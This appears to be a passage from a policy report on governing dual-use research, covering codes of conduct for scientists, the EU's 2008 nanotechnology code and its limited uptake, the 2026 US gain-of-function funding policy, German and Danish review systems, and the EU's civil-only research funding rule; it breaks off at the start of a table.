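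The Swiss study, which is more detailed, involved 46 people in three discussion sessions and a panel. They included 28 senior scientists, 12 postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, four support staff and two people from outside academia. About a quarter worked on viruses or bacteria. People who handled dangerous pathogens, and some synthetic biologists, discussed misuse regularly. The others thought awareness in their fields was low, even among biosafety officers and managers, and graduate students said their courses had not covered misuse. Participants came from more than 30 academic institutes, of which only one reportedly had specific guidelines for responsible behaviour. These were small discussions, not a representative survey. People who accept an invitation to talk about biosecurity are probably more interested in it than most, so awareness elsewhere may be lower.

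The Swiss Academy of Sciences had intended the discussions to lead to a code. Most participants doubted that one would be useful, and many disliked the restrictive, negative tone of the existing texts. Some wanted fundamental values instead of rules, and others wanted more specific rules. The academy instead published a brochure with six issues to consider and examples from real projects. The federal laboratory at Spiez, which works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, later adopted a dual-use code for its own staff.

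In 2010, NSABB staff searched online for the codes of 50 scientific and professional associations. Fourteen had a code on dual-use research, a statement on biosecurity or social responsibility, or a stated plan to write a code. The board compared this with five societies in 2006 and called the increase notable. But the later figure includes plans and general statements, so the two may not be comparable. The search also could not show whether members had read the codes or whether societies punished anyone for breaking them.

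In the Netherlands, the 2007 code influenced a code for collections of biological samples. But Dando and colleagues conclude that nobody implemented codes based on the 2007 code on a large scale, and they attribute this to the enormous effort needed to engage working scientists.

No study appears to have measured whether a dual-use code changed what scientists did, and the nearest evidence is indirect. In a 2009 study, Schuurbiers, Osseweijer and Kinderlerer interviewed Dutch researchers about a new general code of scientific practice. The researchers found its principles almost self-evident but could not see how to apply them in practice. An analysis of two national surveys of 4,000 American faculty members and doctoral students found that a department's climate significantly affected the norms its members accepted. This suggests that colleagues matter, but the analysis did not test the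 effect of codes. Most members of the NSABB's focus groups said that codes had affected them positively, which is weak evidence because people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

The NSABB concluded that codes can be effective in raising awareness, although its literature review quoted Rappert's remark that little is known about their effectiveness in practice. A funder could collect better evidence without much difficulty by introducing a code at some universities a year before others and comparing how many projects scientists in each group referred for advice on misuse.

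### The treaty talks in late 2026

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed codes of conduct in four programmes of meetings since 2003. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists a code for scientists as one of its two main initiatives at the 2016 review conference, and in 2018 the Chinese government and the treaty's support unit held a seminar on the draft in Tianjin. Whether to endorse the resulting guidelines is now a minor question for a working group that members set up in 2022 to strengthen the whole treaty, including by addressing its lack of verification. The group must agree its report by consensus.

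The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the chair's text of October 2025, would encourage states to promote voluntary codes and have them "welcome" the Tianjin guidelines as "one of the useful models". The United States had supported endorsing the guidelines in 2022. But in December 2025 it refused to accept a paragraph that endorsed them without mentioning any others, according to CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), which attributes the change to politics in Washington.

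By the session of 17–21 August 2026, the draft said that states "acknowledge" the guidelines. The United States proposed deleting the sentence, and Iran preferred "take note". China pointed out that an earlier text had said "endorse" and would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates ended the week with 93.5% of the whole text agreed formally or informally. All of that agreement is provisional, because no state has to keep to it if the full report fails (CBW Events, *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

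The choice of verb matters less to laboratories than to diplomats, because the guidelines would remain voluntary under any of the wordings and universities can already use them. The October 2025 draft also proposes an international network to produce free teaching materials on biological security and arrange exchanges of students and staff. That would do more to reduce the ignorance that Australia described in 2005.

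The working group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. Its last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, and any report would go to a review conference in 2027.

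## The European code of conduct for nanotechnology research

The European Commission issued a voluntary code of conduct for nanotechnology research in February 2008, and it is one of the few such codes whose uptake researchers have measured. By late 2010, only the Dutch government had formally adopted it, and about half of the specialists who answered a survey had never heard of it.

### Seven principles and 27 guidelines

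Promoters of nanotechnology in the early 2000s feared the kind of public resistance that biotechnology had met, according to *The past and future of RRI*. European Commission officials shared the worry. Their 2007 consultation paper, *Towards a Code of Conduct for Responsible Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies Research*, described public acceptance as a precondition for selling products based on nanotechnology.

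The code is an annex to a recommendation to member states, and both texts are in the European Commission's *Commission recommendation on A code of conduct for responsible nanosciences and nanotechnologies* (2009). It covers all research on man-made nanoscale matter, with no exemption for military work. It is for governments, employers, funders, researchers and any person or civil society group with an interest in the subject. Its seven principles are:

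- meaning: the public should be able to understand the research, which should respect fundamental rights and serve people's wellbeing;
- sustainability: research should be safe and ethical, and should not threaten people, animals, plants or the environment, now or in future;
- precaution: researchers should anticipate harm to health and the environment and take proportionate precautions;
- inclusiveness: everyone with a stake in the research should have access to information and a part in decisions;
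- excellence: research should meet the best scientific standards;
- innovation: the way research is governed should encourage creativity and growth;
- accountability: researchers and their organisations should remain accountable for the effects of their work on present and future generations.

Of the 27 guidelines that follow, only clause 4.1.7 mentions dual-use research. It says that ethics committees and "competent authorities" should evaluate how ethical review requirements apply to such research, especially how restrictions on informed consent or on publishing health-related results would affect fundamental rights. An army testing a nanoparticle drug on soldiers, for example, might want to limit what it told them and keep the results secret. The clause does not define dual-use, require anyone to review a particular project, or mention the risk that someone could use published results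 to make a weapon.

Three other guidelines restrict research:

- funders should not support areas that could violate fundamental rights or ethical principles, such as artificial viruses that might cause disease;
- research organisations should not work on non-medical enhancement of people that leads to addiction, or that serves only to improve physical performance illicitly;
- researchers should avoid deliberately putting nano-objects into the human body, or into food, toys and cosmetics, until studies of long-term safety are available.

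The first resembles the US government's 2026 ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, except that the European version was voluntary. The second is much narrower than the moratorium Altmann had wanted on all non-medical changes to the body, and would allow a legal, non-addictive implant that speeds up a soldier's reactions.

The third was the hardest to apply. Suppose a European team wanted to develop slow-release nanoparticles like the American ones that carry naloxone. On a literal reading, the team should wait for long-term safety studies, but nobody can do those studies in people without giving them the particles. The risk that somebody would load the particles with poison would come up only if an ethics committee acted on clause 4.1.7 or the team followed a general encouragement to think about future implications.

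The Commission promised to revise the code every two years and asked member states to report annually on what they had done. The Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, was less enthusiastic. In September 2008 it invited member states only to "take note" of the recommendation and asked the Commission to review the text by February 2010. Ministers thought nanotechnology merited particular attention, but they also pointed out that the principles of responsible research apply equally to every field, which raised the question of why nanotechnology needed its own code.

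### Who had heard of it and who had adopted it

The EU funded a project, NanoCode, to find out how the code was being used and to help more people use it. Its ten partners came from eight European countries, Argentina and South Africa. They began with reports on each country, which Mantovani, Porcari and Azzolini (2010) summarised in *Synthesis report on codes of conduct, voluntary measures and practices*. Governments and companies had started many projects on the safety and ethics of nanotechnology, and many of these followed similar principles. But hardly anyone had adopted or recommended the code itself, and people mentioned it only sporadically.

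The Netherlands was the exception. Mantovani and colleagues describe the Dutch government in one passage as planning to make compliance a condition of funding, and in a later one as having put a contractual obligation to follow the code into its current call for research on high-tech systems and materials. The government therefore carried out the plan, at least for that call. This was in line with the Commission's recommendation that states draw on the code for their funding criteria. Dutch trade unions and civil society groups still doubted that the code would ensure responsible research, and there seems to be no study of whether the obligation changed what grant holders did.

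Between August and October 2010 the project also ran an online survey, which received 304 replies. The partners then interviewed 118 people and held focus groups with another 35. Grobe, Kreinberger and Funda (2011) report the results in *Stakeholder's Attitudes towards the European Code of Conduct for Nanosciences & Nanotechnologies*.

| Survey finding | Share | People who answered |
|---|---|---|
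| Had heard of the code before the survey | 52% | 298 |
| Thought it an appropriate way to apply the seven principles | 75% | 237 |
| Had heard directly from the Commission or a related body about the debate on the code | 15% | 235 |
| Said that their organisation had adopted the code | 21% | 118 |
| Said that their organisation's guidelines or mission statement mentioned it | 8% | 175 |

The adoption figure is probably too high. Only 25 people said their organisation had adopted the code, and 186 did not answer the question. If none of those 186 belonged to an adopting organisation, the share falls to about 8%. Some organisations sent a single agreed reply while others sent several, so these are counts of people, not institutions. Respondents also overestimated government adoption, as 41% of those who answered thought their government had adopted the code.

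Awareness of the code depended heavily on whom the partners asked. In France, where they invited about a thousand people, including many ordinary laboratory scientists, only about 30% knew of it. In the other countries with a lot of nanotechnology research, the partners approached selected experts, and 58 of 69 knew of it. The code was much better known among people who make nanotechnology policy than among people who do the research.

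More than 80% of respondents agreed with most of the principles, but 17% disagreed with the principle of accountability, more than with any other. One respondent asked whether Albert Einstein should be held accountable for the bombing of Hiroshima. Translation caused part of the disagreement, because the German and French words for accountability come close to meaning legal liability. German organisations wanted the principle changed before they would discuss adopting the code. Other respondents feared that the clause on putting nano-objects into the body would halt research in medicine, food and cosmetics.

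Of those who answered the survey's question about how organisations identify possible harm from their research, 48% said their organisation required a plan for assessing risk before it funded a project, and 24% said it considered potential dual uses. The second figure does not measure the effect of clause 4.1.7, because an organisation could consider dual uses without having read the code.

### What "responsible" meant to researchers

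In *The notion of 'responsible development' in new approaches to governance*, Kjølberg (2010), at the University of Bergen in Norway, used the code as the starting point for conversations with nanotechnology researchers. Kjølberg identified six types of reaction and drew three meanings of responsible research from them.

In the traditional view, scientists are responsible for doing good science, and politicians and others decide what to do with the results. The remark about Einstein reflects this view. In a second view, which is closest to the code's, scientists must also discuss their work with the public and respond to its concerns. The last view adds that scientists should examine their own values and moral choices and question the instructions they receive. Kjølberg considers this as important as dialogue, and the published version of the study, *Conversations About Responsible Nanoresearch*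 (2011), concludes that it is the crucial element missing from the code.

A scientist who holds the traditional view could support nearly everything in the code and still think that misuse is someone else's responsibility. But the study cannot show how common that view is. Kjølberg worked closely with the university's nanotechnology researchers and acknowledges that they may have known the team's opinions, but doubts that this affected their answers.

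### Other voluntary schemes

Britain got its own code at almost the same time, when the Royal Society, an industry association, a government-backed nanotechnology network and the investment firm Insight Investment launched the Responsible Nano Code in October 2008. It also has seven principles, but they are for the boards of companies and other organisations that develop, make, sell or dispose of nanotechnology products. A board should take responsibility for the organisation's use of nanotechnology, protect workers and the public, consider wider social effects, and report on how it follows the code. The British code has no precautionary principle and puts no limits on research. Mantovani and colleagues found little sign that organisations had implemented it by 2010, and they suggest that it was one reason the European code received so little attention in Britain.

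Governments also asked companies to report voluntarily which nanomaterials they made or used, so that officials could judge whether new safety rules were needed. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. A year later it estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the different nanoscale materials likely to be on the market. Few companies agreed to the part of the programme that involved testing their materials. A British scheme that ran for two years from September 2006 received 13 responses.

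| Scheme | What it involved | Uptake | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| European code, 2008 | Following seven principles in research | One government; 25 survey respondents said that their organisation had adopted it | None, except for Dutch grant holders |
| Responsible Nano Code, 2008 | Board oversight and public reporting | Little by 2010 | None |
| US reporting programme, 2008 | Data on materials, and in some cases tests | About 90% of materials unreported | None |
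| British reporting scheme, 2006–2008 | Data on materials | 13 responses | None |
| Swiss retailers' code, 2008 | Safety information from suppliers | High | Possible loss of the largest retail customers |

Companies had reasons to withhold information. It was often confidential, gathering it cost money, and handing it over might lead to regulation. A company that reported honestly could end up worse off than a competitor that did not. The Swiss retailers' code worked differently because its members, including Coop and Migros, controlled much of the market, so a supplier that refused to give them information risked losing its main customers.

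Governments eventually made reporting mandatory. The French parliament voted in 2010 to make companies declare products that contain nanomaterials, and the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a reporting rule in 2017.

### How the code fell out of use

According to *Responsibilisation phenomena*, a legal article on the code, the Commission held a second consultation in 2009 and 2010, and the NanoCode survey served as a third. NanoCode then produced a "MasterPlan" for revising and spreading the code and a "CodeMeter", a tool for organisations to assess their own compliance. Both were announced in November 2011 (Nanowerk, 2011). The revision and the problems of adoption in member states were also on the agenda of a conference held during Poland's EU presidency that year, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. But the Commission never issued a revised code.

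In Horizon 2020, its funding programme for 2014 to 2020, the European Commission extended the idea from nanotechnology to every field of research. It promoted "responsible research and innovation" under the headings of public engagement, open access, gender equality, science education, ethics and governance. Many respondents to the NanoCode survey had asked for something like this, arguing that principles such as precaution and excellence were not specific to nanotechnology. The new approach kept the code's commitment to involving the public but dropped its restrictions on particular kinds of nanotechnology research. Misuse had no heading of its own and would have had to come under ethics.

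People disagree about what the discussion of responsibility achieved. Kjølberg concludes that the willingness to debate responsibility was a step towards more responsible research. *From Nano to Quantum* repeats a criticism by the research consortium DEEPEN that "responsible development" of nanotechnology had taken the form of a conversation that everyone was invited to join. The survey gives the critics some support, since many respondents agreed with the principles but few said that their organisations had adopted them.

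The Commission does not appear to have repealed the code, but the code is a recommendation, and recommendations are not binding under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1989 that national courts must still take recommendations into account where they help to interpret other rules, so a judge could in principle refer to the code.

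The Commission's 2011 recommendation defining "nanomaterial" has lasted better than the code of conduct. The Commission issued a new version in 2022. Officials had a reason to keep the definition up to date because EU chemicals law relies on it, whereas no law relied on the code.

### Why so few adopted it

The code's breadth may help explain why companies ignored it, but it cannot be the main reason. The code was broader than other voluntary codes on nanotechnology, according to The Broker's *EC code of conduct for responsible nanotechnology*, and 69% of survey respondents thought it too general. Some wanted different rules for different materials, while others wanted a code for all research. But companies also ignored the American reporting programme, which was specific, and Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own code, covers the whole industry and has the backing of 53 national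 associations. Breadth probably did more harm by making it unclear what an organisation would have to change after adopting the code.

The lack of any incentive to adopt the code explains more of its limited uptake. Of 146 people who answered, 61% said that their organisation already followed other codes or guidelines, so another one offered them little. Adoption could even look like a disadvantage. One respondent suggested that a government promoting the code would imply there was something "special", and possibly bad, about nanotechnology.

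The lack of a sanction probably also limited uptake, which was best in the Netherlands and among Swiss suppliers, where refusal had consequences. Mantovani and colleagues concluded that organisations are likely to implement measures well only if they impose the measures on themselves or face precise sanctions or incentives. Two cases are limited evidence, and both had other advantages. The Dutch government had run a coordinated nanotechnology policy since 2006, and the Swiss retailers dominated their market. The Responsible Nano Code shows that coming from industry is not enough for a code to succeed.

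In the survey, 58% of respondents said that voluntary codes needed "teeth", meaning monitoring and enforcement. They suggested measures ranging from publicly naming offenders to cutting off grants and making the code law. But sanctions would not have influenced the many researchers who had never heard of the code, and funders would have struggled to enforce a duty to future generations because scientists and lawyers understood it differently.

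The emphasis on safety explains the neglect of clause 4.1.7 better than it explains the failure of the whole code. Most of the public argument was about whether nanoparticles were toxic, and legislators responded by including specific requirements for nanomaterials in a 2009 EU cosmetics law. Mantovani and colleagues compared the European code with others on matters such as risk assessment, standard terminology and responsible marketing, but not on dual-use review. One survey respondent did say that military research could not meet the principles of sustainability, precaution, accountability or inclusiveness. Altmann had wanted codes like this one to extend to military laboratories. The European code formally did, but it contained no guidance written for them.

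## How institutions and funders review risky projects

The European nanotechnology code recommended that ethics committees consider dual-use research, but nobody had to submit projects to them. Funders can make review compulsory by refusing to pay for unreviewed work, as the United States does for the life sciences. Germany relies mainly on advisory committees at universities and research institutes, while Denmark requires laboratories to hold a government licence.

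### One project in the US system

The U.S. government's July 2026 policy applies to every scientist and institution that receives federal money for life-science research. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF) and allows funding for "potential DGOF" only after an outside review. The university in the earlier example, which wants to know whether classical swine fever virus could escape the pig vaccine, might apply to the U.S. Department of Agriculture for funding.

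The scientist leading the project must first decide whether it is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, potential DGOF research or neither, and confirm the answer in a written attestation. If the answer is "neither", the attestation is negative. The university's appointed DGOF contact then certifies that the application is accurate, and the application proceeds like any other.

If the project might belong in either category, the scientist takes it to the university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with enough biological expertise to judge it and no conflicts of interest. The government encourages universities to include local residents and members of their biosafety committee, but it does not reserve a seat for a security specialist. The committee and the scientist write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before the university applies. For the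 swine fever study, the benefit might be an earlier warning that farmers need a new vaccine. The risks would include the escape of a virus that vaccinated pigs cannot resist.

If the Department of Agriculture wants to fund the study, the scientist and the committee write a full risk-benefit assessment and a "risk mitigation plan". Despite its name, the plan must set out changes to the experiment that will keep it from becoming DGOF, rather than ways to do dangerous work safely. It must also include safeguards such as better cybersecurity, restricted laboratory access and early notice to journals. To avoid DGOF, the swine fever team might, for example, give up its altered virus and test the vaccine only against strains already circulating on farms.

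The plan then goes to a single independent review body for the whole government. Its members must cover fields from molecular biology and veterinary medicine to ethics and law enforcement, and intelligence agencies can give it information. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable". Work that is critical to national security or that responds to a declared public health or agricultural emergency can get a faster review, of 30 days or less. If swine fever reached American farms, the vaccine study might qualify for the faster review.

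The review body only makes recommendations, and the Department of Agriculture would make the final decision. If the department funds the study, the university's committee must check at least once a year that the team is following the plan.

The team also has to keep reassessing its work. For example, the virus might change during the study and vaccinated pigs might unexpectedly fall ill. If the research may now be dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the university's contact, its committee and the funding agency within 24 hours. That may be too little time to repeat the test and rule out a mistake, so the government should expect some false alarms.

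### Audits and penalties

Most projects will never reach the review body, because their scientists will attest that they are neither DGOF nor potential DGOF. The body may check a random sample of up to 25% of these negative attestations each year, but it has no required minimum. Even at 25%, a wrong attestation would have only a one in four chance of being checked. Auditing at that rate could also take a lot of work. If agencies received 10,000 negative attestations in a year, it would mean reading 2,500 files.

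The penalties are heavy enough to matter even if audits are rare. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules may lose current federal funding and be ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. This can happen both for deliberately signing a false attestation and for failing to recognise and report unexpected DGOF. An agency may treat a scientist's violation as the employer's, so one laboratory's mistake could put grants across a university at risk. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, notes that these penalties are not automatic.

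Agencies must also state in each grant that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover up to three times its losses from people who obtain federal money by deception. Private whistleblowers can also bring these cases, and their suits may expose more false attestations than the audits do.

The policy places few limits on privately funded research. Universities and companies that take federal life-science money must report any privately funded dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, or potential DGOF research, once a year, but the policy does not forbid it. Organisations with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar reviews, though the policy warns that failing to do so could count against them if they later apply for funding. The government acknowledges that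 it would need new legislation to stop all such work.

### Burden and vagueness

A scientist who flags a harmless project loses some months, while one who misses a dangerous project could lose five years of funding, so the safest career choice may be to avoid the subject. Lawfare's *Let the Experts Shape U.S. Biotech Regulations* made a similar objection to earlier federal proposals, arguing that their vagueness about pathogens and experiments would lead institutions to avoid too much research. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology has a similar worry about the new policy. He said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect, prevent and treat disease.

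Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the US government intends its new policy on high-risk pathogen research to discourage all research on infectious disease, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* article. She and Marc Lipsitch both expect uncertainty to delay studies that carry almost no risk of causing disease. Lipsitch had cautiously supported the 2025 executive order behind the policy, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported.

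Weighing benefits will be as hard as forecasting harm. In *High Risk Research* (2026), the GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed the literature on the riskiest gain-of-function research. It found a broad consensus that the work can endanger safety and security, but no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines and drugs. A university committee could therefore defend either a high or a low estimate of the benefits.

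The government describes its policy as "a single, clear standard", but the text contains contradictions. CITI Program noticed that one part requires a review committee only at institutions whose federally funded research has the potential to be DGOF, while another requires one at any institution with federal life-science funding. Under the second reading, a small college whose only grant is for counting migratory birds would need a committee of five experts, even though it does no dangerous experiments. It would also have to train its researchers on DGOF every year and keep records of who had accepted the policy. The funding agencies could settle such questions by issuing guidance, but they may not have done so yet.

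### Missed deadlines and suspended projects

The policy came out more than ten months late. President Trump's Executive Order 14292, of 5 May 2025, set aside the 2024 rules and gave the White House science office 120 days to write new ones, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. That put the deadline in early September 2025, but the policy is dated 20 July 2026 and the White House released it on 28 July. Later deadlines run from the policy's "issuance", so it is somewhat unclear which of the two July dates they count from.

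| Task | Time allowed | Deadline, counted from 20 or 28 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies set up the independent review body | 90 days | 18 or 26 October 2026 |
| Agencies publish guidance; officials list foreign "entities of concern" | 120 days | 17 or 25 November 2026 |
| Institutions set up review committees, appoint contacts and start training | 180 days | 16 or 24 January 2027 |

The policy's introduction gives agencies 180 days for their guidance instead of 120, so an agency that missed the November deadline could argue that it still had time.

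As of 5 December 2026, neither the review body nor guidance from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) appeared to have been publicly announced. Officials may have met their deadlines without publicity, but the government has to name the body's members, so it would be hard to start reviewing projects in secret. Institutions still have until January, but they may have to design their procedures before they know what the agencies will accept.

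The delays matter because the executive order also suspended federal funding for work that might be DGOF. NIH began terminating and suspending funding with its *Implementation Update* (2025), a notice of 18 June. The notice's own definition of DGOF, reproduced in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), covered work that could cause disease by making a microbe or toxin more harmful or easier to spread. Universities had to act quickly. The University of Michigan (2025) gave its scientists until 25 June, a week after the notice, to assess their own work.

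About half of the 40 projects that the NIH suspended that summer were experiments on tuberculosis, 虎嗅网 reports. Scientists do not usually expect tuberculosis to cause a sudden pandemic, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics. Other suspensions puzzled researchers because the projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly. The NIH later suspended at least several more projects.

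Drug-resistant tuberculosis is a serious disease, so it would be reasonable to review some of these experiments. But the suspension was designed to last a few months and has continued for well over a year. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that the suspended projects cannot go to review until both the guidance and the review body exist. Scientists are losing time, and probably staff and samples, to a delay for which the agencies face no penalty.

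### Four projects in seven years

In 2014 the United States paused some influenza, SARS and MERS experiments while the government studied their risks and benefits and wrote a permanent policy. It lifted the pause in December 2017. The effect of the pause depended largely on which projects officials decided it covered. In 2016 an NIH committee had to decide whether it applied to a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group critical of the NIH, reports in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that members discussed their concerns but relied on assumptions instead of checking further. The wording of the pause left the committee a lot of room for interpretation, but its members worked for the agency that would fund the experiments.

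By July 2025 the NIH had referred only four projects to the health department's panel under the 2017 policy. GAO reports that three went ahead after scientists changed them or removed some of the work, and that the fourth received no funding. For two of the four, the panel recommended changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks, but concluded that no safer method could answer the same scientific question.

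The number was so low partly because the panel saw only what the NIH sent it. Staff at the NIH's infectious disease institute first screened proposals and decided which ones needed the panel's review. They then let those applicants choose between going to the panel, changing or removing the relevant work, and submitting a new proposal. Most scientists would probably rather drop one experiment than wait for a high-level review with an uncertain result.

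Four referrals could mean that the policy failed, because the NIH overlooked risky projects, or that it worked, because scientists gave up risky experiments before anyone had to forbid them. The public record does not show which, since the health department publishes the outcomes of referred projects but not how many proposals applicants changed to avoid referral. GAO recommended in January 2026 that the department publish more about its risk reviews, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

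The new review body will report publicly on its recommendations every year, which is an improvement. But scientists can still drop part of a project before the body reviews it, and its reports apparently would not include those changes. A count of proposals that applicants changed after an initial analysis would show much more about whether the system works.

Practice also varied within the health department. The emergency preparedness office told GAO that it does not fund gain-of-function research, while the Food and Drug Administration had not refused any pathogen project because of its risks. A single review body might reduce such differences, but each agency will still screen its own proposals first.

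### German advice and Danish licences

In 2014 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, recommended a law that would make scientists consult a central commission before starting dual-use research of concern. Parliament did not pass such a law. The Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft and the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, instead asked universities and institutes to set up local ethics committees for "security-relevant research". The two organisations run a joint committee that supports these local committees.

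These local committees consider work in any discipline, including computer science and engineering as well as virology. They generally give advice rather than permits, but the advice can still affect a project, because the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft expects applicants to discuss serious risks of misuse and can take a committee's opinion into account. This approach costs less than the American one, and scientists may be franker with a committee that cannot take away their funding. However, it relies on scientists to recognise problems and bring them to the committee. A small caseload in Germany would be as hard to interpret as the four American referrals.

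Denmark regulates the materials a laboratory holds rather than the research it plans. Under a 2008 law, companies, universities and hospitals need a licence to hold or work with certain dangerous biological agents, and the controls also cover some related equipment and materials. The Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness, a government body, issues the licences and inspects the holders, who must appoint someone responsible for biosecurity. Violations can lead to a fine or imprisonment.

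The Danish licence covers privately funded work, which the American funding policy mostly does not. Inspectors can also check whether a freezer is locked or an inventory is complete much more easily than a committee can predict the outcome of an experiment. Like other list-based controls, though, the licence does not cover unlisted organisms.

The closest American equivalent is the Federal Select Agent Program, whose registration rules apply regardless of who funds the work. GAO notes that the program's annual report includes the number of restricted experiments that officials approved and denied. The United States therefore has both kinds of control, but the legally binding one covers only listed agents.

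### Who should judge

The American system gives local committees the first decision and the national body a later one, in an attempt to balance scientists' preference for science against officials' preference for security. The university committee knows the laboratory and can visit it, but its members may be the applicant's colleagues, and their employer wants the grant. The national body has access to intelligence and no stake in the university's income. However, it may give too much weight to unlikely threats, because its members would be blamed for a disaster but not for the failure to develop a vaccine.

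Neither institutional nor national reviewers are sure to have the right expertise. A university with a large virology department can easily find five qualified people, though some may have a conflict of interest because they collaborate with the applicant. A small college may have no virologist at all. At the national level, a few dozen experts would have to judge projects on any microbe that affects people, animals, crops or materials. In the swine fever study, the decisive question might be how foreign governments would react to an outbreak, which is a matter for trade economists.

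NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be able to judge their own work, 虎嗅网 reports. This is partly true, because an outside body will now review the difficult projects and can audit the supposedly easy ones. But the funding agencies set up the body, some of its members will be officials, and the agency that wants to fund a project can reject the body's recommendation.

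### Proposals for an independent authority

Before the new policy appeared, several people who had worked on US biosecurity policy wanted a more independent arrangement. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) proposed a new body to protect American leadership in the life sciences. GAO has recommended for years that a single federal entity assess the combined risks of the country's high-containment laboratories, including privately funded research. By December 2025 nobody had acted on the recommendation.

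The main proposal in Congress is Senator Rand Paul's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025). The bill and its House counterpart would create an independent board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk life-science research. A committee sent the Senate bill to the full chamber in September 2025.

The important difference is that the board would have the power to approve funding, so an agency could not overrule it as it can overrule the new review body. A law would also be more permanent than the 2026 policy, which a later president could set aside by executive order, as President Trump did with the 2024 policy. Removing a board created by Congress would normally take another act of Congress.

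Under the U.S. House text, the board could add new categories of research by majority vote and publish them in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. This would let it respond to a new technique without waiting for Congress, but it would also let a narrow majority greatly expand the rules. Universities that already complain of vagueness would also have to keep up with the changes.

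Another Senate bill would, according to GAO, ban federal research grants to institutions that do gain-of-function work on certain pathogens, such as influenza viruses and coronaviruses. A university could lose money for cancer research because of one influenza project. Such a rule is hard to evade and needs little judgement about individual experiments, but it would mostly hurt people who had nothing to do with the risk.

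An independent board would remove the funding agency's conflict of interest, but it would still depend on scientists to identify risky projects and on experts to predict results. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* includes the option of allowing such research only in laboratories that meet prescribed standards for design, construction, operation and maintenance. This option relies less on prediction, since an inspector can check a ventilation system before an experiment begins. The standards would reduce the danger of an accident, but they wouldn't stop somebody from reading the results and misusing them.

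## Funding rules that separate civilian from military research

Reviewers who judge projects individually have to predict what each might lead to. A funder or university can avoid some of that work by refusing to support any military research. The European Union applied such a rule to its main research programme, dozens of German universities promised to work only for peaceful purposes, and Japan's science council told universities to be careful about whose money they took. All three positions have weakened since 2022.

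### The EU's civil-only rule

Horizon Europe is the EU's research and innovation programme for 2021 to 2027. Article 7(1) of its founding regulation requires projects to focus exclusively on civil applications. According to the European Commission's *White Paper on options for enhancing support for research and development* (2024), the Commission had proposed in 2018 that the programme should focus on civil uses, but not exclusively. The European Parliament and national governments made the focus exclusive and kept military research in the European Defence Fund, which pays only for defence applications.

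Applicants declare that their project has an exclusively civil focus. Expert evaluators then score the proposals, and ethics and security reviewers can question the successful ones or attach conditions to the grant. Eligibility depends on the project's aims. A defence company can take part if its work in the project is entirely civil, and scientists can use goods that need an export licence. However, the Commission should not fund a proposal that includes a defence application.

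Under a rule that funds only civilian research, a team that wants to build a nanoscale gas sensor for factories can apply. If the team adds a version for soldiers' masks, the proposal becomes ineligible, even if the chip is identical. This gives the team a good reason not to mention military uses. American reviews of dangerous biology research have the opposite aim of getting scientists to point out possible misuse.

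The civil-only rule controls the aims of EU-funded research but has little control over its end use, so armies can still use the results of a civil project. The uses of basic research may be unknown at the start, and a finished civil product may need little adaptation for military use. The European Innovation Council (EIC), the part of Horizon Europe that backs start-ups and risky inventions, has supported companies making drones, crewless vehicles and cybersecurity tools for civil customers. The Commission and the European Defence Agency search the results of civil programmes for military potential, and the European Defence Fund has special calls for bringing civil inventions into defence.

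### The EU makes exceptions

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the separation harder to defend politically. In its January 2024 white paper, the Commission offered three options:

- keep the rule, but share more results between the civil and defence programmes and label projects with dual-use potential;
- remove the word "exclusive" from selected parts of the next programme;
- create a separate fund for dual-use research.

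ALLEA (2024), a federation of academies, welcomed more exchange between the programmes but had concerns about a separate fund. The Commission had itself warned that such a fund could add complexity and duplicate other programmes, according to Science|Business' *EU Commission launches bid to expand funding of dual-use research*.

The European Commission admitted that the EU had no agreed definition of dual-use for funding purposes. The European Investment Bank required most of a company's expected revenue to come from civilian applications, while EU export law covers anything that can serve both civilian and military purposes. A drone maker that expected to earn 70% of its revenue from armies would fail the bank's test, although its drones could be dual-use under export law.

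In 2025 the Commission proposed letting the EIC support dual-use companies. The proposal left open which countries could take part, and national governments responded by proposing limits, according to Science|Business' *Governments want to limit participation in dual-use and defence research projects*. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* of the European Parliament and Council came into force on 23 December 2025. It keeps the civil-only rule but makes two exceptions.

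| Part of Horizon Europe | Dual-use projects | Defence projects |
|---|---|---|
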